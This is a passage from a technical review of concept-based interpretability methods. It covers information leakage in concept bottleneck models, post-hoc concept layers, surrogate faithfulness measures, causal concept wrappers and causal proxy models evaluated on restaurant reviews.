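A low value on this measure can also be misleading, because the scores may still determine the label. On Shapes3D, another set of generated images, the measure was only 2.5% for the omitted floor and wall colours under the weak penalty, but label accuracy was still 100%, compared with 29.7% for the autoregressive model. The measure covers the colours and not the label.

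Moreau and colleagues penalise concept-task leakage (CTL) directly. Their model, f-CBM, takes a text and an image together and uses CLIP, a pair of networks that map texts and images into a shared space. Computing CTL normally involves sorting scores into bins, which provides no gradient for training, so they estimate it with smooth curves instead. They also let each concept's contribution to a class follow a learned curve rather than a straight line, because when the label predictor is too simple, training favours concept scores that carry extra information.

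On news articles in four categories, adding the penalty cut CTL from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy went from 98.18% to 97.97%. Inter-concept leakage also fell, although the penalty did not target it, as the worked example would suggest. The results on 15 bird species were less tidy:

| Bird species, 15 classes | Accuracy, smaller CLIP | CTL, smaller CLIP | Accuracy, larger CLIP | CTL, larger CLIP |
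|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concept layer | 91.3% | – | 95.8% | – |
| Independent training | 66.2% | 0.032 | 72.3% | 0.025 |
| f-CBM | 79.3% | 0.026 | 85.3% | 0.045 |

With the larger CLIP model, f-CBM was more accurate than independent training but also leaked more.

A score is weaker evidence when the model was trained to optimize it, so the correction test matters more here. On the news articles, f-CBM was the only one of four methods whose accuracy kept improving as Moreau and colleagues replaced more of its concept scores with the reference values. However, the reference values are soft scores that Moreau and colleagues produced by measuring how similar each text and image was to a description of the concept. If the reference for "athletic performance" already separates food articles from technology articles, the penalty treats that separation as part of the concept.

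### A bypass that leakage scores miss

Both leakage formulas contain only concepts, concept scores and labels, so neither accounts for a route by which the model predicts the label without using its concept scores.

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found such a case with a benchmark of cartoon robots. The task is to sort the robots into two types, and the researchers set the rule that links body parts to type. In the version described here, the concept list covered six of the ten foot shapes, so it lacked information the rule needed. They compared four designs:

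- a standard concept bottleneck model;
- a *concept embedding model*, which represents each concept with a learned list of numbers instead of one score;
- a *probabilistic* model, which represents each concept as a distribution over such lists;
- an *energy-based* model, which learns how well images, concepts and labels fit together.

They computed both leakage scores and ran a test. They rounded a model's own concept predictions to "present" or "absent" and wrote them back in as if a user had supplied them. No concept changes value in this test, so a model that relies only on concept values should lose no accuracy. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots selected for correction.

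| Model | CTL | ICL | Own answers written back | True answers written in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

The energy-based model has almost no leakage by either score because, as Skirzyński and colleagues explain, it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts until someone corrects a concept. Writing the model's own concept predictions back as corrections exposes this bypass, since any correction makes the model predict from its concepts. The standard model has about thirty times the CTL but loses no accuracy in the same test.

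Skirzyński and colleagues computed the leakage scores from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little. More runs would not remove the blind spot, because an unrelated image classifier with accurate concept scores attached would still score zero on both measures.

Almudévar and colleagues got a very different result for energy-based models because they examined the internal representation instead of the concept predictions. On Shapes3D, that representation removed 47.1% of the uncertainty about the omitted colours, compared with 45.5% for a network trained without concepts.

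The formulas can also miss leakage inside the concept scores because they are computed from single scores or pairs of scores. Suppose half the birds of each species face left. One score's decimals could encode whether the bird faces left, and another's could encode whether that answer matches a code for its species. Neither score alone contains information about the species or the other score, so CTL and ICL are both zero, but a label predictor that reads the two together identifies every bird's species.

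### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal. Real concept lists are usually incomplete. A list that omits "scales", for example, may not be enough to identify reptiles. A label predictor that receives pure concept values can't recover what the list leaves out, so an accurate model needs some other source of information about the input.

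Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it supplies that information without interfering with corrections. The definition splits each concept's representation into a part that a correction overwrites and a residual that it leaves alone, and sets two conditions:

- *Sufficiency*: the residuals contain all the information about the label that the input has and the true concepts lack.
- *Localisation*: given everything else in the representation, the part that a correction overwrites adds as much information about the label as the true concept would, given the other concepts.

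The worked example has no such split. One number holds both the concept and the species, so a correction destroys the leaked information.

Espinosa Zarlenga encourages benign leakage by adding a training penalty for label errors made when every concept has its true value. The main test used bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 extra unnamed units reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without them. The model with the extra units predicted concepts about as accurately and benefited more from corrections to them.

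The critics largely agree about accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues accept that a strict bottleneck must lose accuracy when the concepts are incomplete, and their results show large losses. The critics disagree about corrections and the value of the explanation.

Leakage doesn't always ruin corrections. In the robot benchmark, the concept embedding model lost accuracy when given its own answers but gained accuracy when given true ones. The probabilistic model lost accuracy even with true answers. Both models were trained with random corrections, which Espinosa Zarlenga regards as an approximate form of the added term. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute the probabilistic model's failure to concepts it could not detect in the image, for which it had learned nearly identical representations of "present" and "absent". Training with corrections therefore helps but doesn't guarantee that they will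 work.

Leaked information may also be of little use on unfamiliar inputs. A simple classifier fitted to robots with feet unlike any in training could identify their foot shape from the concept embedding model's representations with 99% accuracy, but the model's own label predictor made little use of this information. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges concerns about changes in the data and reliance on accidental patterns, but sets them aside as problems of neural networks in general.

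*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes the middle position that leakage about the task can be useful if it is well controlled, but leakage between concepts is always undesirable. The two are hard to separate when the concept scores carry the extra information, because scores that each encode the label also carry information about each other, as the two-concept example showed. Separate units, like the 500 in Espinosa Zarlenga's model, can at least hold the extra information outside the concept scores.

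Espinosa Zarlenga argues that critics rarely say which definition of interpretability they mean, which makes their claims impossible to refute. The paper also offers evidence that the leaky model uses concepts normally. On average, the leaky and independent models shared 4.31 of their five largest weights for each species, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent models with different random starting points.

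Faithfulness gives the critics' claim a testable meaning. The 22 concept scores explain the leaky model's predictions only to the extent that those predictions depend on them. Matching the largest weights doesn't establish that dependence, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the 26-point difference in accuracy suggests that the unnamed units matter a great deal. Researchers could measure how much they matter with an interchange intervention, in which they swap the 500 units between pairs of photographs, keep the 22 concept scores fixed, and count how often the predicted species changes.

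Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. But if a label predictor receives only hard concept values, those values account for its whole decision, even if it is often wrong. When the predictor also receives the unnamed units, the concepts account for an unknown share of its decision.

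## Concept layers added to a trained network

A concept bottleneck model explains only its own predictions, but researchers can also add a concept layer to a trained network, making a *post-hoc concept bottleneck model*. A projection π maps the frozen network's last activations *a* to concept scores, and a new output layer *h* replaces the original output layer *g*, so the new model outputs *h*(π(*a*)) instead of *g*(*a*).

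Both start from the same activations, so a concept score can contain only information that the target network preserved up to that point. This links the explanation only weakly to the target network, because *g* may not use everything that π can extract from *a*.

### Accurate predictions from meaningless concepts

A learned output layer can compensate for a projection that means nothing. Suppose *a* consists of two numbers, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the original network outputs "goldfinch" when *a*₁ − *a*₂ is positive. Someone picks two arbitrary mixtures of these numbers and gives them names:

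- "yellow belly" = 2*a*₁ + *a*₂
- "black crown" = *a*₁ + *a*₂

A new output layer computes 2 × "yellow belly" − 3 × "black crown", which equals *a*₁ − *a*₂. Its predictions match the original network's on every photograph, including the errors, although the concept names are arbitrary.

Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a general version for activations that lie in a flat subspace with *m* dimensions. If *g* is linear and there are at least *m* random concept scores, some *h* can recover *a* from the scores and apply *g*, reproducing the original output exactly. Real activations probably lie near a curved surface, which requires more random scores and a more flexible *h*. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, accuracy approached that of the unmodified network as the number of random concepts grew. Models with concepts from standard sources were only marginally more accurate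 than random-concept models of the same size.

Training *h* on the target network's outputs instead of the correct labels would not solve this, because the predictions in the toy example already match the network's perfectly.

Some designs also add a *residual term*, *r*(*a*), which reads the activations directly:

output = *h*(π(*a*)) + *r*(*a*)

The residual restores accuracy that an incomplete concept list would lose, but it also lets information bypass the concepts. If every layer is linear, *r*(*a*) can equal *g*(*a*) − *h*(π(*a*)), and the sum *h*(π(*a*)) + *r*(*a*) is then the original output, whatever the concepts are. To measure how much the concepts contribute, researchers have to remove *r* and count how many predictions change.

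### Whether the scores match their concepts

Because *h* can mask a bad projection, Schmalwasser and colleagues evaluate π separately. They call a projection *faithful* if it minimises the expected value of *L*(π(*f*(*x*)), *c*) over the task's images, where *f* is the frozen part of the network, *c* holds the true concept values and *L* measures the mismatch. This differs from faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense because the definition includes neither *g* nor the original prediction. A projection that detects yellow bellies perfectly would meet the definition even if the target network relied on thistles.

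The images of a task rarely come with concept labels. One workaround is to learn the concepts from a separate, *auxiliary* dataset, but stripes on a fabric sample may look quite different from stripes on a bird. Schmalwasser and colleagues take a bound on the resulting error from the theory of learning across datasets:

task error ≤ auxiliary error + ½*d* + *s* + λ

where

- the two errors are the average absolute errors of the concept scores on each dataset;
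- *d* measures how different the two sets of images are;
- *s* allows for the limited number of images;
- λ is the lowest combined error that a single projection could reach on both datasets. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat it as negligible, on the assumption that each concept means the same thing in both.

They estimate *d* by training a simple classifier on the network's activations to tell the two datasets apart. If its error rate is ε, then *d* is about 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. When *d* is 2, the bound allows an average error of 1, the maximum for scores between 0 and 1, so it guarantees nothing. The estimate is still useful for comparing auxiliary datasets because it needs no concept labels for the task. Its correlation with the actual change in concept error was above 0.9 on synthetic images and above 0.85 on bird photographs.

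The other workaround is to label the task's own images with a vision-language model, which relates images to text. Labeling errors do little harm if they are unrelated to the activations, because they cancel out in training. But if the model labels an image "boat" whenever it detects water, its errors correlate with the activations for water, and the "boat" score will learn to respond to water too.

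Schmalwasser and colleagues tested both workarounds on Elements, a set of drawings in which each object has a shape, a colour and a texture. The task was to sort single objects into 36 classes. They compared the learned output layer with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right.

| How the projection learned its concepts | Concept accuracy on the task | Accuracy with learned output layer | Accuracy with fixed rule |
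|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Very different images, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random label noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned output layer was almost perfect in every case. With the fixed rule, random label noise did little damage, as the theory predicts, but the vision-language models' systematic errors did a lot.

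The Grounding DINO result also shows a weakness in the other measures. Its projection had the best concept accuracy of the three trained on a model's labels, but the fixed rule barely beat the roughly 3% expected from guessing. Most concepts are absent from any one drawing, and Grounding DINO often failed to detect those that were present, so the projection presumably scored well by predicting "absent" too often. Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose ranking labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations. Grounding DINO has the lowest, and therefore best, value at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, but these differences are small and the ranking does not predict the fixed-rule results.

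Finding the right concepts also doesn't guarantee avoiding leakage, or vice versa. The projection trained on true labels from the task had a concept error of zero, but its learned output layer scored 0.56 on a leakage measure where 0 means no leakage. The projection trained on very different images had a concept error of 0.49, but its leakage with the fixed rule was zero by definition, because that rule cannot learn to use extra information. Similarly, a "yellow belly" score that responds to yellow flowers is wrong even if the rest of the model doesn't use it as a code for the species.

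### How a surrogate can inflate faithfulness

None of these tests involves the original output layer. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, by Kumar and Ahuja, examines methods meant to explain that layer. These methods discover concepts as directions in the activations instead of using a list supplied by people, and they give each concept an importance for each class. The paper leaves concept bottleneck models out of the comparison because they are meant to replace the original network.

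Researchers test such an explanation with a *surrogate*, a rule that computes an output from the explanation, and compare the result with the network's output. Kumar and Ahuja argue that earlier surrogates did too much of the computation themselves. ICE rebuilds the activations from the concept scores and passes them through the original output layer. ConceptSHAP, by Yeh and colleagues, trains a two-layer network to rebuild them. Users see concept scores and importances, but neither surrogate uses the importances, and a person could not rebuild the activations mentally. A close match with the network's output therefore reflects a computation that is not part of the explanation.

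Other tests delete the most important concepts and measure how much the network's performance drops. Kumar and Ahuja reject these tests because setting a concept to zero may not remove only that concept, and it can create activations unlike any that real images produce.

Their alternative, SURF, computes the score for class *i* directly from the explanation:

*ŷ*ᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ *p*ᵢₖ

where *p*ᵢₖ is the score of concept *k* for that class and αᵢₖ is its importance. The rule has no learned parameters and the same linear form as the network's final layer. SURF then reports two errors across all classes. One is the average absolute difference in class scores. The other is half the summed absolute difference in class probabilities, which is the share of probability that would have to move between classes for the two outputs to match.

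Kumar and Ahuja checked the measures on a classifier for Caltech-101, a set of photographs of everyday objects and animals. They started with a perfect explanation, the final layer's weights, then randomised the importances, and then the concept directions as well. The table gives the share of images for which the surrogate and the network had the same top class.

| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and directions |
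|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

ConceptSHAP's surrogate, which has about a million learned parameters, did best when the concepts were random, much as the new output layer did in the toy example. It scored 9% with the perfect explanation, which looks like a training failure, since those concept scores contain everything needed to compute the network's output. The ICE surrogate could not detect random importances. With random importances, SURF still matched the top class on 97.5% of images, but its probability error rose from 0 to 0.86, which is why SURF compares every class. The check somewhat favours SURF, because the perfect explanation is a set of linear weights and SURF is a linear rule.

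They then ranked seven methods, each with five concepts per class:

| Method | Same top class | Probability error | Class score error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 |

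The sparse autoencoder, which learns features, only a few of which are active at once, came closest to the network's predictions but still misplaced about a fifth of the probability. Rankings depend on the task, and on face attributes MCD had a lower class score error (2.83) than the sparse autoencoder (3.16). ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can fully account for the network's class scores only by adding residuals, which have no readable meaning and so cannot appear in the explanation.

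Most of these methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, which Kumar and Ahuja think explains much of the error. A user who only wants to know why one photograph was labeled "goldfinch" may not mind if the goldfinch concepts fail on pictures of chairs, but the low rankings are more serious for anyone who wants a description of the whole output layer.

For the final layer, a low SURF error is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement between an explanation and a model's outputs usually is. The layer is linear, so if the weighted concepts gave the right class scores for every possible activation, the explanation would compute the same function as the layer. This would not show that the concepts are named correctly, or how the earlier layers computed them. SURF does not apply to earlier layers because their effect on the output is not linear.

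### Training concepts to cause the output

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, take a different approach and train the added layers so that the present concepts drive the output. Their model, CCW-Net, is a *wrapper* around a frozen network, which they call the backbone. It works as follows:

1. The backbone turns an input *X* into its last internal activations, *Z*.
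2. A small new network turns *Z* into a vector *M*ⱼ for each concept. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, represents whether the concept is present, and its direction represents how the concept appears in this case.
3. A new output layer combines the vectors, giving each a learned weight, and produces the output *Ŷ*. A vector of length zero adds nothing to the combination.

The original output layer is not used, and *Z* can affect *Ŷ* only through the concept vectors. Unlike a single score, a vector can hold a lot of information besides the concept's presence.

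The wrapper trains on the task error, the concept error and four further losses. Let *h*(0) be the output when every vector is zero, and *Y* the output that the wrapper should produce. Three differences then describe the effects of the concepts:

- *T* = *Ŷ* − *h*(0) is the effect of all the vectors together.
- *A*ⱼ is the effect of adding vector *j* alone, starting from *h*(0).
- *S*ⱼ is the effect of replacing vector *j* with one typical of the opposite label and leaving the others alone. A separate generative model supplies the replacement.

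The losses are averages over the training data of these quantities:

| Loss | Formula | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Σ ‖*S*ⱼ‖² over absent concepts | Absent concepts have no effect |
| Sufficiency | ‖*h*(0) + Σ *A*ⱼ − *Y*‖², sum over present concepts | Present concepts alone add up to the right output |
| Independence | ‖*T* − Σ *A*ⱼ‖², sum over all concepts | Separate effects add up to the total |
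| Presence | Σ max(0, β‖*T*‖ − ‖*A*ⱼ‖)² over present concepts | Each present concept has at least an equal share |

Here β is 1 divided by the number of present concepts.

One test task is to steer an aircraft that follows another, with its nose pointing ahead of the other aircraft in "lead pursuit" and behind it in "lag pursuit". Suppose "lead pursuit" and "climb" are present, the right command is 0.8, and the wrapper outputs 0.8. With all vectors at zero, the output is 0. On their own, the vectors for "lead pursuit", "climb" and "dive" add 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, and the one for "lag pursuit" adds nothing. Sufficiency is satisfied because 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The four separate contributions sum to 0.9, so the independence loss is (0.8 − 0.9)² = 0.01. The presence loss is also 0.01, because "lead pursuit" falls 0.1 short of its equal share of 0.4. If inserting a typical "dive" vector lowers the output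 to 0.6, and inserting a typical "lag pursuit" vector has no effect, the necessity loss is (0.6 − 0.8)² = 0.04.

The necessity loss trains the wrapper to ignore "dive" when someone switches it on during a climb, so a user who corrected a missed concept without switching another one off might see little change. This is tolerable for climbing and diving, which can't happen at the same time, but it would undermine corrections to concepts that can occur together.

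### Measuring the effect of each concept

To measure the effects, Rountree and colleagues use *mediation analysis*, a method from epidemiology and economics that divides an effect among the intermediate variables it passes through. For the aircraft, one comparison works like this:

1. Collect test cases labelled "lead pursuit, climb" and others labelled "lead pursuit, dive".
2. For a given test case, draw similar cases from both groups.
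3. Build hybrid sets of concept vectors, taking some from a climbing case and the rest from a diving case. The "climb" and "dive" vectors always come from the same case.
4. Switch one concept's vector at a time from its climbing version to its diving version, record how the output changes, and average over every order of switching.

A concept's share of the effect is

ρⱼ = ‖IEⱼ‖ / Σₖ ‖IEₖ‖

where IEⱼ is the average output change that passes through concept *j*. The main result is the total share of the present concepts, which should be close to 100%.

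For the aircraft, IEⱼ comes only from comparisons in which concept *j* keeps its own label. The comparison above therefore measures how much the vectors for "lead pursuit" and "lag pursuit" move the output when a climb becomes a dive. The output may move because the degree of lead pursuit differs, or because information about climbing has leaked into the "lead pursuit" vector. The score separates present from absent concepts, but it can't distinguish these two explanations.

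CarRacing, a driving game, has the concepts "straight", "left" and "right", exactly one of which is present at a time. The concept that is present changes in every comparison, so its share in this task includes the effect of changing its label. The baseline for both control tasks is CW-Net, an earlier wrapper that uses one score per concept and none of the four losses.

| Task and model | Mean squared output error | Share through present concepts |
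|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, CCW-Net | 0.125 | 94.5% ± 2.2 |
| Aircraft, CCW-Net without the four losses | 0.124 | 88.1% ± 4.3 |
| Aircraft, CW-Net | 0.122 | 50.0% ± 6.2 |
| CarRacing, CCW-Net | 0.0419 | 89.8% ± 2.5 |
| CarRacing, CCW-Net without the four losses | 0.0419 | 87.5% ± 4.9 |
| CarRacing, CW-Net | 0.0015 | 33.1% ± 1.6 |

CW-Net's shares match an even spread across concepts, since two of the four aircraft concepts and one of the three driving concepts are present at a time. It predicted the concepts with at least 90% accuracy on both tasks, so accurate concept predictions don't guarantee that the output depends on the right concepts. Most of CCW-Net's advantage comes from its architecture. The four losses added about six points on the aircraft task, and their effect on CarRacing was within the margin of error.

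The losses made much more difference when Rountree and colleagues added a placebo concept to the aircraft task. The placebo should have had no effect, but 98.2% of the measured effect passed through it without the losses and 28.2% with them. Mislabelled concepts caused a similar problem. In a larger version of the wrapper, 10% label noise cut the share of the effect passing through the present concepts from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy hardly changed.

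For the 200 bird species in CUB, Rountree and colleagues used a simpler test. They set one concept at a time to "absent" and measured the change in output. Present concepts accounted for 91.3% of the change in CCW-Net and 41.6% in an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Neither model used the four losses, so the test compares only the architectures. On average, only about 7 of the 112 concepts were present, so many small effects from absent concepts could add up to more than half of the change in the ordinary model. The backbone had already been trained on about 80% of the test images, which makes CCW-Net's 99.6% concept accuracy hard to interpret.

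### Whether the wrapper explains the backbone

Rountree and colleagues state that their causal claims cover only effects inside the wrapper. A standard worry in mediation analysis is that a hidden factor influences both the intermediate variables and the outcome. The wrapper avoids this by design, because nothing reaches the output except through the concept vectors. But this would be true of a wrapper around any backbone, so the 94.5% describes the new output layer, not the policy that originally flew the aircraft.

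How much can be learned about the backbone from the wrapper depends partly on what *Y* is. The paper calls *Y* the expert's output, but its source differs between tasks. For the aircraft, *Y* appears to be the frozen policy's command, and for CarRacing it comes from recordings released with the frozen policy. These wrappers learn to imitate their backbones, and their output error measures how much the two disagree. For the birds, *Y* is the correct species, so the wrapper is a new classifier that uses the backbone's features and isn't trained to reproduce the backbone's mistakes.

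The wrappers do not always imitate the backbone closely. On CarRacing, where controls run from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 1, the square root of the error is about 0.20 for CCW-Net and 0.04 for CW-Net. Both wrappers could drive the track, but this does not show that they agree with the backbone. The CarRacing version of CCW-Net in the table reduces each concept vector to a single number. In a larger version with sixteen numbers per concept, the error fell to 0.0025 (a square root of 0.05), but the share through present concepts also fell, to 75.3%.

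A wrapper that perfectly copied the original network's commands could still reach them in a different way. An interchange intervention on the backbone would test this directly. Researchers could replace the part of *Z* from which the wrapper reads "climb" with the same part from a diving case, then run both the wrapper and the original output layer on the result. If only the wrapper's command changed, "climb" would explain the wrapper but not the backbone.

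## Causal proxy models on restaurant reviews

In CCW-Net, a concept's effect is a change in the wrapper's own output. The test for *causal proxy models* is harder because it compares the effects these models predict with changes in the target network's output. This requires pairs of inputs that differ in one concept, and crowdworkers have written thousands of such pairs for restaurant reviews.

### Reviews with one thing changed

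Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) built the *CEBaB* benchmark from 2,299 reviews on the restaurant booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote the reviews as if one part of the visit had gone differently, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers labelled four concepts in every text (*food*, *service*, *ambiance* and *noise*) as positive, negative or unknown, meaning not mentioned, and five rated the text from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched what the editor had been asked to write.

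Abraham and colleagues give the example of a four-star review that reads "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Making the lobster terrible lowers the rating to two stars, making the decor lousy lowers it to three, and making the waiter friendly raises it to five.

The target networks are language models that Abraham and colleagues trained to predict the star rating. Their main example is BERT, a small model from 2018. They trained each network on 1,755 texts, using only one version of each review so that the network could not learn a concept's effect by comparing a review with its edits.

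### Measuring the effect of a concept

The *individual causal concept effect* (ICaCE) is the change in the target network's output when one concept in one review changes. Abraham and colleagues estimate it as

ICaCE = *N*(*x*′) − *N*(*x*)

where *x* is the original review, *x*′ is the edited one, and *N* gives the target network's probabilities for the five star ratings. An explainer *E* receives the original review and a description of the change, but not the edited text, and predicts the same five differences. Its error is

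ICaCE error = average over test pairs of Dist(*N*(*x*′) − *N*(*x*), *E*(*x*, change))

where Dist is a measure of distance. With invented probabilities, the change to terrible lobster might look like this:

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target network, original review | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Target network, edited review | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
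| Actual effect | +0.20 | +0.40 | −0.05 | −0.45 | −0.10 |
| Effect predicted by the explainer | +0.10 | +0.30 | 0.00 | −0.35 | −0.05 |

Abraham and colleagues use three distances:

- *L2* is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two effects. Here it is √0.035, or about 0.19.
- *Cosine* distance compares only the directions of the two effects. Here it is about 0.01, because the explainer moves probability between the right ratings.
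- *Normdiff* compares only their sizes. The actual effect has size 0.64 and the predicted one 0.47, so it is 0.17.

An explainer that predicted no change at all would have an L2 error of 0.64 on this review.

Changing the food from negative to positive raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in the crowdworkers' ratings. The same change for service raised BERT's rating by 1.42 stars but the crowdworkers' by only 0.98. A faithful explanation of BERT has to reproduce the 1.42-star effect, even though it describes how diners judge restaurants less accurately.

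### The S-Learner

One of the stronger methods in the original comparison was the *S-Learner*, which Abraham and colleagues adapted from research on treatment effects. For the lobster review it works as follows:

1. A separate BERT model reads the review and predicts the four concept values: food positive, ambiance positive, service negative, noise unknown.
2. A logistic regression, fitted to the target network's outputs, turns these values into probabilities for the five ratings.
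3. To predict the effect of bad food, the method changes the food value to negative, runs the regression again and subtracts the first result from the second.

This is a concept bottleneck model trained on the target network's outputs instead of the correct ratings. It doesn't use the target network's internal states. It also predicts the same effect for any two reviews with the same four concept values, so it can't distinguish strong praise for the lobster from mild praise.

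Most of the methods that Abraham and colleagues tested did no better than a simple baseline. The baseline predicts the labels the edited review should have, finds another real review with those labels and runs the target network on it. Abraham and colleagues suggest that some methods may do well because they are closely connected to the original model.

### Two ways to build a proxy

Wu and colleagues used the edited reviews for training as well as testing. Their proxy *P* has the same architecture as the target network and starts as a copy of its weights. Training then changes the proxy while the target network stays fixed. Both versions of the method include an imitation loss:

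*L*(mimic) = CE(*N*(*x*), *P*(*x*))

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the proxy's probabilities match the target network's. The versions differ in how they signal to the proxy that a concept has changed.

The *input-based* proxy receives the original review with an extra token *t* at the end, which stands for a change such as "food becomes negative". The token starts with random values and acquires its meaning in training:

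*L*(input) = CE(*N*(*x*′), *P*(*x*; *t*))

The *hidden-state* proxy receives no such token. Wu and colleagues reserve a slice of its internal state for each concept and use *interchange intervention training*, the method that Geiger and colleagues applied to the two-variable network earlier. One training step on the lobster review goes like this:

1. Pick a *source* review with negative food, perhaps a complaint about burnt pizza at another restaurant.
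2. Run the proxy on the source review and save its food slice.
3. Run the proxy on the lobster review, but overwrite its food slice with the saved one.
4. Compare the proxy's output with the target network's output on the edited review, in which the lobster is terrible, and adjust the proxy to reduce the difference.

The loss is

*L*(hidden) = CE(*N*(*x*′), *P*(*x*, with slice *H* set to its value on the source review))

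During this step, only the swapped slice can carry the information that the food was bad, so training pushes information about food into that slice. Wu and colleagues add a smaller loss that trains a classifier to predict each concept's label from its slice. In both versions, the loss on edited reviews has three times the weight of the imitation loss.

For BERT, each of the four slices holds 192 of the 768 numbers in the first token's vector at layer 10 of 12, so together they fill it. But the last two layers can also use the vectors of the other words, including "excellent lobster", so information about food can bypass the food slice. Training discourages the proxy from using this side channel but doesn't close it.

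To explain a prediction, researchers run the proxy with the token or the swapped slice, then subtract the target network's output on the original review from the proxy's output.

### Results

Wu and colleagues trained the proxies on 19,684 pairs of human-written texts. These are the errors on the test reviews with BERT as the target:

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Normdiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result on each measure | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
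| S-Learner, with human edits in training | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Input-based proxy | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Hidden-state proxy | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The earlier L2 result of 0.74 also comes from an S-Learner trained without the edits, so adding them helped very little. Wu and colleagues conclude that the proxies' advantage comes mostly from training on the target network's counterfactual outputs, not from extra data. But the S-Learner is a weak test of that conclusion because it reduces every text to four labels and can't use much of what an edit contains.

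When Wu and colleagues replaced the human-edited training pairs with 74,574 pairs of separate reviews whose labels differed in one concept, the input-based proxy's L2 error rose to 0.63. More than half of its advantage over the earlier methods therefore depended on human edits, which few datasets have. The test edits came from the same procedure as the training edits, and some came from the same crowdworkers.

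The hidden-state proxy still rated reviews about as well as the target network, BERT. Its macro-F1, a measure of task accuracy that gives each star rating equal weight, was 0.69, compared with 0.70 for BERT. Wu and colleagues do not report how often the two models' predictions agreed, so it is unclear whether they made the same mistakes.

Wu and colleagues then tested how well each proxy explained itself. They kept the proxy's predicted counterfactual outputs but replaced the target network's outputs with the proxy's own. The hidden-state proxy's L2 error fell from 0.45 to 0.38, and the input-based proxy's fell to 0.42. The hidden-state proxy also explained itself better than it explained its target for the three other networks, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM. Each result comes from only three training runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is consistent.

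"Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations" proposes deploying the proxy instead of the original model, since the proxy performs the task about as well and comes with better explanations. That may be sensible for a new product, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know why the original model rejected an application last year, because the proxy is a different model.

### What the ablations show

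An *ablation* removes part of a method to find out how much it contributes. Wu and colleagues ran several on the hidden-state proxy for BERT:

| Version | L2 | Cosine | Normdiff | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Without the concept-label loss | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Without the interchange loss | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Target network's own weights, no further training | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
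| Random weights | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.08 |

The interchange loss accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The slices also have to come from reviews with suitable labels. With RoBERTa as the target, drawing the source review at random, regardless of its labels, raised the L2 error from 0.47 to 0.72.

The row with the target network's own weights is the most informative about the target. For this row, Wu and colleagues swapped the same slices in the original BERT, and the swaps did not reproduce the effects of the edits. L2 and normdiff are almost equal, as happens when a method predicts hardly any change. This also suggests that an explainer that always predicted "no effect" would score about 0.8, only slightly worse than the S-Learner's 0.73.

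Wu and colleagues also traced which words influenced the output through each slice of a proxy trained with the interchange loss. In their sample review, the noise slice responded most to "loud" and the service slice to "friendly" and "waiter", but the service slice also responded to "delicious". The original BERT showed no such contrasts. In another test, they set the food slice to "unknown" to remove the influence of food. This weakened the correlation between the food label and the predicted rating by 57.5%, but it also changed the correlations for other concepts. Even after this training, the slices separate the concepts only partly.

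Wu and colleagues tried several layers and widths for the slices and used the ones that scored best, which put the concepts in layer 10 for BERT and layer 8 for RoBERTa. They measured those scores on the test reviews, so the reported errors may be slightly too low.

### Whether the proxy explains its target

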